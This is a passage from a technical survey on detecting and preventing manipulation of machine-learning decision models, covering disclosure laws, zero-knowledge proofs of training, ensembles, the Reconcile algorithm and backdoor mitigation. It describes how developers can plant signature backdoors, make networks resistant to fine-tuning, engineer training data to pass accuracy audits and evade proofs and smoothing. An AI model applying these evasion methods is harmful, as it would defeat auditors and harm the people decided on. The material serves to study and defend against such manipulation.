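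### What the law requires

Chou and colleagues surveyed 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings. They started from existing collections, including one of 25 audit policies for the public sector, and used a language model to search for more. They read and classified the results by hand. The 54 include only about 42 different documents, because the EU AI Act, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act are each counted under five sectors.

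| Sector | Routine disclosure | Disclosure on request or in some cases |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Documentation; for California car insurance, the model or its formula | Queries; the model and its training data |
| Forensic DNA analysis | Documentation or internal review only | Source code or queries, through the courts |
| Public-sector AI | Documentation; internal review only under US federal policies | Queries; source code; the model and its training data |
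| Hiring tools | Documentation | Queries; the model and its training data |
| Credit scoring | Documentation | The model and its training data |
| Expert evidence in court | Documentation | Source code; code and data to rerun training |
| General laws on automated decisions | Documentation | Queries; the model and its training data |
| Bank risk models | Documentation or internal review only | Code and data to rerun training |
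| Bail and sentencing tools | Documentation; in California, the model or its formula; in Idaho, the model and its training data | The model and its training data |
| Peer-reviewed research | Documentation | A pre-registered analysis |

Eight of the court rulings concern DNA software. In five of these cases the parties got access to source code, in one they could query the software, and in two they got only documentation. In the other three cases, on insurance, teacher evaluation and sentencing, the parties also got only documentation.

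No sector requires pre-registration, although some researchers do it voluntarily, so none of these rules would reliably catch soft manipulation. Protection against hard manipulation is also weaker than the table may suggest. Only three of the 54 entries allow access to both the code and the data needed to rerun training, and only on request or in some cases: the US federal disclosure rules for civil trials, those for criminal trials, and an EU standard for bank risk models. Under the other rules, an auditor may get the model and its training data, but not the code needed to produce an unedited version for comparison. That access could still reveal that the model is implausibly large or contains a signature verifier.

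New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the few rules that specifically require an audit. Employers who use automated tools in hiring or promotion must have them audited for bias and notify candidates. CIO Dive reported that enforcement would begin on July 5, 2023. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while the city agency responsible had found one.

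Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. A newer law, the New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), orders a study of how such tools affect employees. But better enforcement of Local Law 144 would not protect an individual candidate from manipulation, because that law's audits report the impact ratio, which one person's result hardly changes.

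Five of the 54 entries are the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The delay matters most for bail and sentencing tools, because Chou and colleagues list the GDPR as offering the same level of access in the other four sectors.

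### Pre-registration, dated versions and public models

Pre-registration means committing to a plan before doing the analysis. It stops soft manipulation only if the plan leaves the developer no choice that could favour the target. As Ganesh and colleagues point out, developers also choose the criteria for selecting the final model. If a plan lists 600 candidate models but lets the developer keep any within 1% of the best, the developer could still choose among those to favour the target. The plan has to name a rule that picks one model, such as the lowest Brier score on a specified validation set.

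A developer who already has the data could also search privately for a model that approves the target, then register a plan that leads to that model. An auditor would later confirm that the developer had followed the plan. Clinical trials largely avoid this problem because the data do not yet exist when the researchers register. For a model trained on past records, an auditor could wait until after registration to release the validation data or draw the random seed. A seed drawn by the auditor would also block the random-number backdoor, but it would not help much if the registered choice of features already favours the target under most seeds.

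Chou and colleagues recommend pre-registration for one-off analyses such as expert evidence in court, where it takes little work because there is only one analysis to plan. They cite US drug trials, which must pre-register their statistical analyses, as a precedent. They did not test how much pre-registration would limit what a manipulator can do. It is poorly suited to models in continuous use, because firms keep retraining them and may change the outcome they predict.

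For those models, Chou and colleagues recommend that firms keep dated versions and judge a contested decision by the version that made it. Otherwise, a firm facing a complaint could train a new model that supports its original decision. To prevent backdating, the firm could publish a cryptographic hash of each version, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The hashes would also make it harder to switch models after an audit, provided someone checks that the firm's answers come from the hashed file.

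The cost of archiving dated model versions is mainly in storage and record-keeping, since the firm must save each version, the software that runs it and the data behind each decision. Dated versions do not help if the manipulation came before the decision. A loan officer who knows the applicant's details can choose a favourable model first, and rerunning the archived model will reproduce the approval. A backdoored model will also give the same answer when an auditor resubmits the triggered application. But the archive preserves evidence that investigators could use if they later obtain the backdoor key.

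A firm can also commit to a specific version of a public, general-use model, such as TabPFN. Hard manipulation then becomes easy to spot, because anyone with access to the firm's copy can compare it with the published one. Soft manipulation becomes harder because there are fewer settings to try. In the experiments of Chou and colleagues, TabPFN had between 16 and 144 combinations of settings, depending on the dataset, compared with 450 for each of the other model families. The firm still has some freedom, because it chooses which past cases and features to give the model.

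A general-use model may also be less accurate than one built for the task, or too slow, as TabPFN was for the wildfire search. And if the publisher has planted a backdoor, every firm that commits to the model will have it.

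## Proving how a model was trained

An auditor can catch an edited model by rerunning the training, but only if the developer hands over the data and code. Developers often refuse, to protect customers' privacy or trade secrets. A proof of training can replace the rerun. It shows that a model's parameters came from a stated training procedure on a particular dataset, and the strongest kind reveals neither the parameters nor the data.

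Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, define the statement to prove. The developer has a dataset D and a model M, publishes a commitment to each, and proves that

M = Train(D)

for the committed M and D, where Train is a public training procedure. A commitment works like a sealed envelope. It reveals nothing about its contents, and the developer cannot later swap them for something else. The proof is zero-knowledge, meaning that it convinces a verifier that the statement is true without revealing anything more. It must also be sound, so that a developer whose model did not come from Train(D) has almost no chance of producing a valid proof.

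### Training logs

Early schemes relied on logs. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that the trainer save intermediate versions of the model, called checkpoints, and record the data used between them. A verifier reruns some of the steps and compares the results. If θᵢ is the model at checkpoint i, xᵢ the data used next and g the training step, the log is valid when

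d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ τ

for every step. Here d measures the distance between two sets of parameters, and τ allows for rounding differences between computers.

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log takes at least as much work as training the model. That might deter a thief who wants to claim someone else's model, but not a manipulator who trained the model anyway. The tolerance τ also leaves room for a small edit in the last step. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) reports that a trainer can sometimes replace the recorded data with other data that produce almost the same updates. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites work by Fang and colleagues that found "systemic vulnerabilities" in the method.

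Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) added two safeguards in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The trainer commits to a random seed in advance, and the verifier tests whether the trainer really used a given example by checking for the temporary overfitting that models show on data they have just seen. These checks caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time. But anyone who reruns steps from a log needs the data, so the trainer cannot keep it secret from them.

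### A proof for boosted trees

ZKBoost is a zero-knowledge proof of training for XGBoost, one of the tree ensembles in the experiments of Chou and colleagues. XGBoost builds its trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Repeating all of this inside a zero-knowledge proof would be very slow, so ZKBoost checks the finished trees against the data:

1. The developer trains the model and commits to the dataset, the trees and the starting score. Settings such as the number of trees are public.
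2. The developer proves that every label is 0 or 1 and that the starting score is the log-odds of the average label.
3. The developer runs every training case through the finished trees, and proves that it ended up in the leaf that its features require.
4. For each leaf, the proof adds up p − y over the cases in it, where p is the predicted probability before this tree and y is the label. It also adds up p(1 − p). If the totals are G and H, the leaf's value must be G/(H + λ), where λ is a public constant that keeps the values small.
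5. Adding the leaf totals together gives G and H for each branching point higher in the tree. From these, the proof confirms that no other way of splitting the cases there would have reduced the loss more, by XGBoost's own formula.

Melissaris and colleagues prove that a model passes all these checks if and only if the training procedure would have produced it. The verifier takes part in the checks but sees only commitments.

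An example shows how step 4 catches hard manipulation. Suppose four loan applicants land in the same leaf. The model has so far given each a 0.5 probability of repaying, and three of them did repay. G is then 3 × (0.5 − 1) + 0.5 = −1, and H is 4 × 0.25 = 1. With λ = 1, the leaf's value is G/(H + λ) = −0.5. XGBoost subtracts a fraction of this value (here 0.3 of it) from each applicant's score, so their log-odds rise by 0.15. A manipulator who changes the leaf's value to −0.9 to get one of them approved would have to prove that G/(H + λ) equals −0.9, when it actually equals −0.5.

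Zero-knowledge proofs usually store each number as its remainder after division by a large prime, so a number that grows too large wraps around to a wrong value. A cheating developer could use this to make a poor split look like the best one. Melissaris and colleagues point out that some earlier proofs were vulnerable to this, and ZKBoost includes range checks to prevent it.

They also had to change XGBoost. Computers round decimals in different ways, so ordinary training has no single correct result to prove. Their version uses scaled whole numbers and replaces the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities with a straight line, which reaches 0 at −2 and 1 at 2. Its accuracy stayed within one percentage point of ordinary XGBoost's. But a firm that switches to the provable version may unintentionally reverse its decisions about some people.

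### What the proof costs

The table gives times for 100 trees of depth 5, using one processor thread.

| Dataset | Ordinary XGBoost | Provable version, training only | Proof, fast network | Proof, slower network | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.02 s | 0.7 s | 19 min | 32 min | 52 GB |
| Credit default | 0.2 s | 6.8 s | 22 min | 38 min | 61 GB |
| Forest cover | 0.5 s | 18 s | 53 min | 93 min | 154 GB |

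For the credit data, the proof takes 22 minutes, about 6,000 times as long as ordinary training. That is practical for a model that a bank retrains every few months. The time grows in proportion to the number of trees but depends little on the number of cases. The credit dataset has 30,001 cases and the breast cancer dataset has 569, yet the credit proof takes only three minutes longer. The proof is also interactive, so a second regulator who wanted to check the model would need a new session with the developer. Melissaris and colleagues say that a version anyone could check would take longer to produce.

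Neural network training is harder to prove because it takes many more steps. Melissaris and colleagues cite a system that proves one step for a network with 10 million parameters in under a second, but the biggest AI models are far larger. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) dispute recent analyses concluding that such proofs are impractical at that scale. This debate matters little for credit scoring or bail decisions, where the models are usually small.

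### Choosing among proved runs

A proof of training stops edits made after training, whether they change one applicant's result or add a signature verifier. However, it covers only the committed model, and the firm could use a different one to make its decisions. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard solution, in which the firm also proves that the committed model produced each decision.

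Proof of training doesn't detect soft manipulation, and neither does having an auditor rerun the training. Chou and colleagues recommend proof of training but note that it certifies only that the computation was possible. The manipulator can try many versions of a model and needs a proof only for the chosen one. At the training speed in the table, trying 2,500 versions of the provable credit model would take less than five hours.

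ZKBoost's training uses no random numbers, so the developer cannot try different seeds. Melissaris and colleagues cite a 2025 attack on proofs for randomised training, in which a dishonest developer picks randomness that biases the model as desired. With ZKBoost, the developer can still make other choices freely unless a pre-registered plan fixes them.

### Certifying the random numbers

A developer who controls the random numbers can also plant a backdoor in them and still truthfully prove that the training program ran as agreed. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies.

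The simplest option is for the client to supply the random numbers as part of the input. The client should do this only after the trainer has committed to the data and settings, because otherwise the trainer could search for settings that give a convenient result. Anyone else who relies on the model must also trust that the client didn't choose the numbers for its own purposes.

Alternatively, the trainer can prove that it sampled the numbers properly. In *Verifiable Dropout*, Lee, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a prototype for dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The verifier sends a fresh number, which the trainer combines with the model's name, the training step, the batch and the layer. The trainer signs the result and hashes the signature to get the seed that determines which units to switch off. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that the trainer switched off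 exactly those units. The prototype caught every attempt to change the seed, the dropout rate or the layer's values. But proving dropout for a single small layer took seconds to tens of seconds, and Lee and colleagues suggest checking only a sample of layers and steps.

Their design uses Ed25519 signatures and assumes that each message has only one valid signature, but someone with the signing key can make many. A dishonest trainer could keep signing the same message until they got a convenient seed. This would allow soft manipulation, though not the Random Fourier Features backdoor. A true verifiable random function would fix this flaw because it permits only one valid output for each input.

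The third remedy is for several servers to generate the numbers jointly with a coin-flipping protocol, an idea that Manuel Blum introduced in 1981. In a simple version, each server picks a random string of bits and publishes a commitment to it. Once all the commitments are public, the servers reveal their strings and combine them, writing a 1 wherever an odd number of strings have a 1. For example, 0110 and 1011 combine to give 1101. If at least one server is honest, the result is random, whatever the others chose. Without the commitments, the last server to reveal its string could see the others first and choose its own to produce any result. A dishonest server can still refuse to reveal its string after seeing what the outcome would be, so the rules must prevent it from forcing a new draw that way.

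Goldwasser and colleagues warn that proving how a model was trained takes the supplier considerably more work than training it. More seriously, in their view, these remedies work only if the client is renting just computing power and can specify the training program. A bank that hires Snoogle for its expertise relies on Snoogle to design the program. Snoogle could then build a signature verifier into the design, or include tampered numbers as fixed constants, and the proof would confirm only that Snoogle's program ran correctly.

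### Engineered training data

The developer usually chooses the data too. Luck and colleagues show how a developer can exploit this to pass an accuracy audit with a bad model, even if it proves that it trained the model honestly. Their example is an insurer that saves money by denying claims. The attack works if the insurer knows the audit cases before it commits to a model, for instance because the auditor uses a public dataset or reuses an old one.

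The insurer puts every audit case into its training data with the correct label. For each feature of each case, it also adds two near-copies labeled "deny", one with that feature slightly raised and one with it slightly lowered. For 1,000 audit cases with 20 features, this makes 41,000 training cases. The insurer then trains a decision tree in the standard way, until every leaf contains only one label. Luck and colleagues prove that this tree classifies every audit case correctly and denies any claim that isn't almost identical to one of them.

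They tested a variant on six public datasets, including COMPAS, Adult and German credit. One model had over 99% accuracy on the audit data but less than 30% on fresh data from the same source, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common answers. A similar attack made models look almost perfectly fair in the audit, although in use they based their decisions almost entirely on sex. Both attacks worked even when the developer knew only a small fraction of the audit cases. Standard statistical tests that compare the training data with the audit data usually missed the tampering, because the attacker can add extra copies of the audit cases until the two datasets match. The proofs cover decision trees, and early experiments suggest that variants work on XGBoost and neural networks.

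Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published certification schemes and found that six were at least partly vulnerable. The cryptography in these schemes is sound, but it certifies a model's performance only on the audit data.

In their solution, the developer commits to the model before the auditor draws fresh cases, then proves how the committed model performs on them. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5% and tests 10,000 cases with a margin of two percentage points, so that a model passes if its error rate on those cases is at most 7%. A model with a true error rate above 9% then has less than a 0.1% chance of passing. An audit normally reveals its cases to the developer, so the next audit needs either new cases or further cryptography to keep the cases hidden.

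Fresh audit cases would expose the insurer, but not a developer who engineers the data to change one person's result. In the earlier example of the leaf with four applicants, suppose the developer invents four more who resemble the target and repaid. If the splits stay the same, G becomes −3 and H becomes 2, so the correct value of the leaf becomes −3/3 = −1. This doubles the increase in the target's log-odds, and the proof of training confirms the new value. An accuracy audit is no more likely to detect this than any other change to a single decision.

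Fresh cases also don't help with properties of the training itself, such as differential privacy. Differentially private training adds noise to limit how much any one person's record can affect the model. A developer can include the same record several times, which weakens this protection, and still prove that it added the required noise. Luck and colleagues suggest that people could sign their own records, so that the developer would have to prove that each record came from a different person. They leave open how to do this efficiently and whether it would stop other kinds of engineered data.

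Melissaris and colleagues propose combining the proof of training with a proof that the data came from an approved source, such as a census. That would rule out invented applicants, but the developer could still omit real ones whose records hurt the target's chances. To prevent this, the source would have to certify the complete dataset. The developer could then choose only the features and the training settings.

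## Comparing, combining and switching models

Comparing a model's prediction for one person with those of other, equally good models can expose a choice of features or settings that favours that person. The other models can also vote on the decision, help correct the suspect model or replace it.

### The range of predictions for one person

*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) defines a person's viable prediction range as the range from the lowest to the highest probability that any model in the Rashomon set gives them. In its example, two classifiers perform almost equally well and make the same yes-or-no decisions, but one puts the risk in a particular case at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. Counting reversed decisions would miss this difference, which would matter to a borrower whose interest rate depends on the predicted risk.

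For logistic regression, an optimisation program can find the range of probabilities a person could receive. The method is similar to the one Marx and colleagues used to compute ambiguity, but it searches for models that give the person at least a certain probability, such as 0.6, rather than the opposite decision. Repeating the search for a grid of probabilities gives a range that may be slightly too narrow, because the program tries only the values on the grid. For neural networks, no search can guarantee a range this close to the true one, so an auditor has to train or edit many models and accept a range that may be much too narrow.

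For large models, a range of predictions over the whole Rashomon set would be nearly useless. By Theorem 4.1, for almost any scored decision, some edited model within the tolerance reverses it, so almost everyone's range would include both a yes and a no. The comparison has to be limited to models that an honest developer might have trained, and someone has to decide which models qualify.

The developer should not choose the comparison models, because a manipulator could leave out those that contradict the reported prediction. An auditor can confirm that the range of predictions is wide by running the models at its two ends and checking their accuracy. No similar check can confirm a narrow range, because a contradicting model may exist that nobody submitted. The auditor would have to search for one, which requires the training data or a good substitute.

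### Ensembles that abstain

A firm could decline to make an automatic decision whenever equally good models conflict. Its abstention rate would then equal the ambiguity, as Watson-Daniels and colleagues point out. At a 1% tolerance, based on the models Chou and colleagues found by searching, the firm would have to abstain for 4.6% of people in the Adult dataset and 48.5% in the German credit dataset.

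*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proposes a rule that can return a prediction even when a few models disagree. The developer trains several models that differ only in random choices, such as the seed, and takes a vote. A statistical test then calculates the probability of a vote at least this lopsided if each model had decided by coin toss. If that probability is at most 5%, the ensemble returns the majority decision. Otherwise it abstains. The table shows the votes this requires and the resulting abstention rates.

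| Models | Votes needed | German credit | Adult | Taiwanese credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | more than 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 9 | 29.1% | 4.3% | 3.9% |
| 15 | 12 | 20.5% | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| 20 | 15 | 16.5% | 2.4% | 2.3% |

An ensemble of five models always abstains because even unanimous agreement could be due to chance, as five fair coins all land the same way 6.25% of the time. In these tests, ensembles of ten or more models never gave anyone opposite decisions. Single models from the same pool gave conflicting decisions to 57% of the people in the German credit dataset.

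Black and colleagues prove that for any person, the ensemble has at most a 5% chance of returning a decision other than the one most training runs would give. This guarantee holds only if the members are a random sample of training runs. Suppose 30% of runs approve a certain applicant. Twenty random runs have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of producing the 15 approvals needed. But a manipulator who trains 100 models will have about 30 that approve the applicant, and can submit 20 of those as a unanimous ensemble.

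An auditor can prevent this by drawing the random seeds after the training procedure is fixed, as with pre-registration. However, the guarantee covers only that procedure, which the developer may have chosen to favour the applicant.

A manipulator may also want the ensemble to abstain. Between 6 and 14 approvals out of 20 would send the case to a human reviewer, and reaching that range is much easier than getting 15 approvals. If the manipulator is a loan officer who also reviews the difficult cases, they would then decide the case themselves.

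Ensembles protect better when different suppliers train their models without coordinating. A backdoor in one of 20 models changes one vote, which can turn a bare majority into an abstention but cannot reverse a decision.

In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) warn that models can agree and all be wrong. They therefore also measure how much each model's prediction varies when the input changes slightly, and send unstable cases to an expert. In their experiments with language models, this let through far fewer wrong predictions than checking a single model, but referred moderately more cases. The stability measure might also expose a model edited to treat one applicant differently from near-identical ones, but they did not test it against manipulation.

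### The Reconcile algorithm

A vote settles a decision without settling which model is wrong. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, show that data can often settle that too. Nobody can observe whether one applicant's probability of repaying was 0.44 or 0.56, because the applicant either repays or doesn't. But if one model gives consistently higher probabilities than another to a large group, the group's actual repayment rate must be well away from at least one model's average. Their algorithm, Reconcile, uses such groups to correct the models:

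1. Find everyone in a held-out dataset for whom the two predictions differ by more than a chosen gap δ. Stop if these people make up less than a chosen share α of the dataset.
2. Split them into two groups, according to which model gives the higher probability.
3. For each group and each model, calculate the error Δ, which is the actual outcome rate minus the model's average prediction.
4. Choose the group and model with the largest μΔ², where μ is the group's share of the dataset. This is the amount by which the correction will lower the model's Brier score.
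5. Add Δ to that model's prediction for everyone in the group, and return to step 1.

Suppose an auditor compares a bank's model with a reference model on 1,000 past loans, with δ = 0.05 and α = 2%. The models differ by more than 0.05 on 100 loans. Suppose also that the reference model gives each of these 100 borrowers a 0.44 probability of repaying, and the bank's model gives each 0.56. The result depends on how many of the 100 repaid.

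| | Reference model | Bank's model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction before | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Prediction after, if 47 repaid | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Prediction after, if 54 repaid | 0.54 | 0.56 |

If 47 repaid, the bank's model is off by 0.09 and the reference model by 0.03. Correcting the bank's model lowers its Brier score by 0.1 × 0.09² = 0.00081. The predictions are now 0.03 apart, so the algorithm stops, and both models reject a new applicant who belongs to this group. If 54 repaid, the reference model is further off, and both models end up approving the applicant. Either way, the decision depends on whether the rest of the group repaid and hardly at all on the applicant's own merits.

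Each correction Reconcile makes lowers a model's Brier score by at least αδ²/16, so the algorithm must eventually stop. The two models' predictions then differ by more than δ for less than a fraction α of people. A corrected model may no longer belong to its original family. For example, a corrected linear classifier is no longer linear. Roth and colleagues argue that predictive multiplicity arises only because developers restrict themselves to one family of models. If two equally accurate models disagree widely, a more accurate one exists, and Reconcile can build it.

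In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran the algorithm 4,517 times on pairs of models for five datasets. It always finished within seven rounds, although the theoretical limit averaged about 2,800. In nearly all cases, no predictions still differed by more than the chosen gap. They also merged larger pools by reconciling one model after another. When they replaced some models with random predictors, two or three were enough to spoil a majority vote, but the merged model stayed accurate as long as the pool contained one good model. This robustness helps little against a manipulator whose models are all accurate.

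The order of merging also affects the result. On the Adult dataset, one order gave a final Brier score of 0.146 and another gave 0.155, about 6% higher. Whoever chooses the order therefore has another way to steer the result, unless an auditor fixes the order in advance.

Roth and colleagues address the objection that the guarantee does nothing for people about whom the models still disagree. They reply that there are few such people, so an institution can refer them to experts or give them the more favourable of the two predictions. Under the second option, a manipulator who wants an approval would only need to make the models disagree.

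Another approach is a "contestable model", which comes with a dataset that outsiders can use to challenge it. A challenger names a group for which the average prediction is wrong, and the model's owner must correct the error. But the rules exclude groups that are too small, so an applicant cannot contest a single prediction this way.

### Reconcile against a chosen opponent

Chou and colleagues tested Reconcile against soft manipulation. They used half of the validation data to choose the reference model and the Rashomon set, and the other half to run Reconcile. Using the same data for both would have favoured the reference model, which they had chosen for its accuracy on that data. They set δ to 0.05 and α to 2%, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

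For each person in the test set, the adversarial partner was the model that reversed the reference decision most confidently. The comparison was the expected result with a partner drawn at random from the Rashomon set. In the table, "changed" means that both corrected models gave the reversed decision, and "disputed" means that they still disagreed.

| Dataset | Changed, adversarial partner | Changed, arbitrary partner | Disputed, adversarial partner | Disputed, arbitrary partner |
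|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 6.5% | 1.07% | 18.8% | 8.5% |
| COMPAS | 30.99% | 7.52% | 15.0% | 6.9% |
| Adult | 8.55% | 1.27% | 71.1% | 16.2% |
| German credit | 41.85% | 19.88% | 7.7% | 3.8% |

An adversarial partner exists only for people whose decision some model reverses, so the percentages presumably cover only those people. That would explain why 80% of cases in Adult were changed or disputed, even though the earlier search reversed only 4.6% of decisions there. If so, the manipulation changed the decision, rather than only making it disputed, for well under 1% of all people in Adult.

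Reconcile restored the reference decision in about three-quarters of the adversarial cases on HELOC, about half on COMPAS and German credit, and only a fifth on Adult. The low rate on Adult is probably due to the stopping rule. Models for that dataset agree about most people, so the algorithm may stop with the target among the 2% it is allowed to leave unresolved. A dispute can also remain because two predictions, such as 0.48 and 0.52, are close enough to count as agreement but lie on opposite sides of the decision threshold.

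The changed decision survived between 2.1 and 6.7 times as often with an adversarial partner as with an arbitrary one. Part of this gap arises because Chou and colleagues counted all arbitrary partners, including those that agreed with the reference model from the start and so had no reversal that could survive. On German credit, both the changed and the disputed rates were about twice as high with adversarial partners, as would happen if arbitrary partners reversed half of the decisions and their reversals survived as often as adversarial ones.

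The researchers defend this choice by arguing that finding a model that disagrees is part of what the manipulator gains. That is reasonable for measuring the manipulator's total advantage, but the comparison does not show that Reconcile performs worse on a deliberately chosen opposing model than on an ordinary model that happens to disagree about the same person.

Small datasets also weaken the algorithm. For German credit, it learned from only about 100 people, so a correction could depend on the outcomes of a few of them. Roth and colleagues show that their guarantee holds with an amount of data that grows as 1/(α³δ²), which is about 50 million cases at these settings, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The algorithm may work well with far fewer.

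The test did not cover hard manipulation, and Reconcile should offer almost no protection against it. A model edited to change one prediction differs from the original for far less than 2% of people, so the algorithm would stop before making any correction. It would also stop for a signature backdoor, because the backdoored and clean models agree on all ordinary data. In both cases the auditor could see the disagreement by running both models on the target's application, but Reconcile would not resolve it.

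### Switching to another model

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, use a set of near-optimal models to defend against an outside attacker who alters inputs to fool the model in use. When the institution notices the attack, it switches to another model from the set without retraining. The researchers prove that the accuracy of the two models on the altered inputs can differ by at most the share of those inputs on which the models disagree, so a near-copy of the attacked model would be a poor replacement.

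In experiments, researchers altered inputs to attack the best of many small decision trees, using full knowledge of its structure. Trees whose predictions on unaltered inputs differed more from the best tree's were generally more accurate on the altered ones.

The same variety can expose the training data. The researchers trained trees on 100 records, revealed up to 200 of the trees, and ran an attack that used the revealed trees to reconstruct the records. The reconstruction became more accurate as they revealed more trees, and improved faster when they chose trees that differed as much as possible. With so few records this is a severe test, and a bank's models would probably leak less about each customer. Hsu and colleagues advise institutions to keep a diverse set of models internally and disclose only a few representative ones. This advice conflicts with publishing many models so that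 outsiders can check a person's prediction range, though a regulator could examine them in confidence.

Switching offers little protection if the attacker designed the models. A supplier who delivers 20 models can put the same signature verifier in all of them, so one signing key would work whichever model the bank uses.

A replacement from an independent supplier would help more. It would contain no verifier for the first supplier's signatures, so a signed application would get an ordinary decision. Switching suppliers is less reliable against triggers that exploit what any model learns from the data, since Eggen and colleagues found that many of their triggers also worked on clean models. The bank also has to know when to switch, and it may never see a reason to if someone uses the backdoor only a few times a year.

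If the bank is the manipulator, the freedom to switch models makes manipulation easier. The bank could switch to a model that gives the result it wants just before deciding a particular application, and describe the change as a security measure. Requiring an outsider to pick the replacement at random, from a set fixed before the application arrived, would remove most of that freedom.

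## Removing backdoors without detecting them

A client who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to neutralise it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare such mitigation to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Replacing the suspect model with one from an independent supplier can also work, but the client then pays for a second model. Changing the suspect model's weights, or the way the client uses it, would be cheaper.

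### Further training

The simplest approach is to train the delivered model a little more to try to disrupt the backdoor. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how the loss would change if each weight alone moved slightly, then moves all the weights in the directions that reduce the loss. If no small change to a single weight affects the loss, gradient descent leaves the network unchanged.

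Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show in Theorem 2.3 that a supplier can rewrite any neural network so that its outputs stay the same but gradient descent leaves it unchanged. The method relies on redundancy. Suppose a network contains three copies of one classifier and returns the majority decision. A small change to one weight affects at most one of the three votes, so the decision and the loss stay the same. A signature backdoor in such a network would survive any number of training steps.

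The client would notice that training had no effect, which is very unusual for a network. The rewriting therefore prevents the remedy from working but might expose the supplier. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave open how far a supplier could protect the backdoors hidden in random numbers in the same way. In the 2026 experiments on deep networks, short fine-tuning removed some backdoors and left others almost intact.

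### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing changes how the client queries the model without modifying the model itself. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proposed it in 2019 as a defence against adversarial examples. The client makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, queries the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. Noise would destroy a digital signature hidden in an input's last digits, so the backdoor's signature check would fail on the copies and the clean part of the model would produce the predictions.

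Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Neekon Vafa, give the guarantee. Suppose the noise added to each number is normal with standard deviation σ, and a share p of the noisy copies get the winning answer. The smoothed model then gives that same answer to every input within a distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the distribution below it. If σ is 0.5 and 90% of the copies agree, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, and no trigger shorter than that can change the answer. If only 60% agree, R falls to 0.13.

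More noise can protect against longer triggers, but it also makes the model less able to distinguish between inputs. With extreme noise, the smoothed model gives every input the same answer. An attacker who knows how much noise the client will add can design a longer trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues warn that neutralising it might take so much noise that the model becomes useless on ordinary inputs.

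The paper's Random Fourier Features backdoor seems to be such a case. Even a random change much shorter than the key makes the new decision almost unrelated to the old one, so noise strong enough to mask the key would make the individual votes nearly random.

Smoothing also works only if the model is right about most inputs near the target. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that a manipulator who knows the target in advance can corrupt the model's predictions for all these inputs. The model then gives the wrong answer for nearly all the noisy copies, while its overall accuracy hardly changes because so few real cases lie near the target. Eve's secret list of favoured taxpayers would survive smoothing if her model also passed all filings very similar to theirs. The face-recognition edit by Zehavi and colleagues has a similar effect, since it works on nearly all photos of the target.

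### Self-correction

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues query the model at random points rather than near the target. Each point looks like a typical input, and they work out the target's answer from the results. The idea comes from research in the 1980s and early 1990s on getting correct answers from faulty programs.

Suppose a program should multiply a whole number by 7 and return the last three digits. A manipulator has made it wrong for 1% of the inputs from 0 to 999, including 123, for which the right answer is 861. The user doesn't need to know which inputs are wrong, or even that the multiplier is 7. For any random number r,

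f(123) = f(123 + r) − f(r)

as long as the user keeps only the last three digits throughout. If r is 500, the program returns 361 for 623 and 500 for 500. The difference is −139, and adding 1,000 gives 861.

r and 123 + r are each equally likely to be any number from 0 to 999, so each has a 1% chance of being an input the program gets wrong. At most 2% of such pairs therefore include a wrong answer, whichever input the manipulator targeted. The user can repeat the calculation with new random numbers and take the median. With five pairs, the median is right if at least three pairs have no wrong answers, so it fails at most about once in 13,000 times. With nine pairs, that falls to about once in 2.7 million.

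This works because a known rule relates the answers for different inputs. The program gives the wrong answer for 123, but its correct answers for other inputs determine the right one.

### The definition of secure mitigation

A mitigator, as Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define it, has black-box access to the supplied model and can draw its own labelled cases from the population. For each population there must be an ideal distribution of clean models, which the defender defines without reference to the supplied model. The mitigator is secure if, for every supplied model with a loss of at most ε₀, it almost always produces a model that

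- has a loss of at most ε₁, and
- comes from essentially the same distribution as the ideal models.

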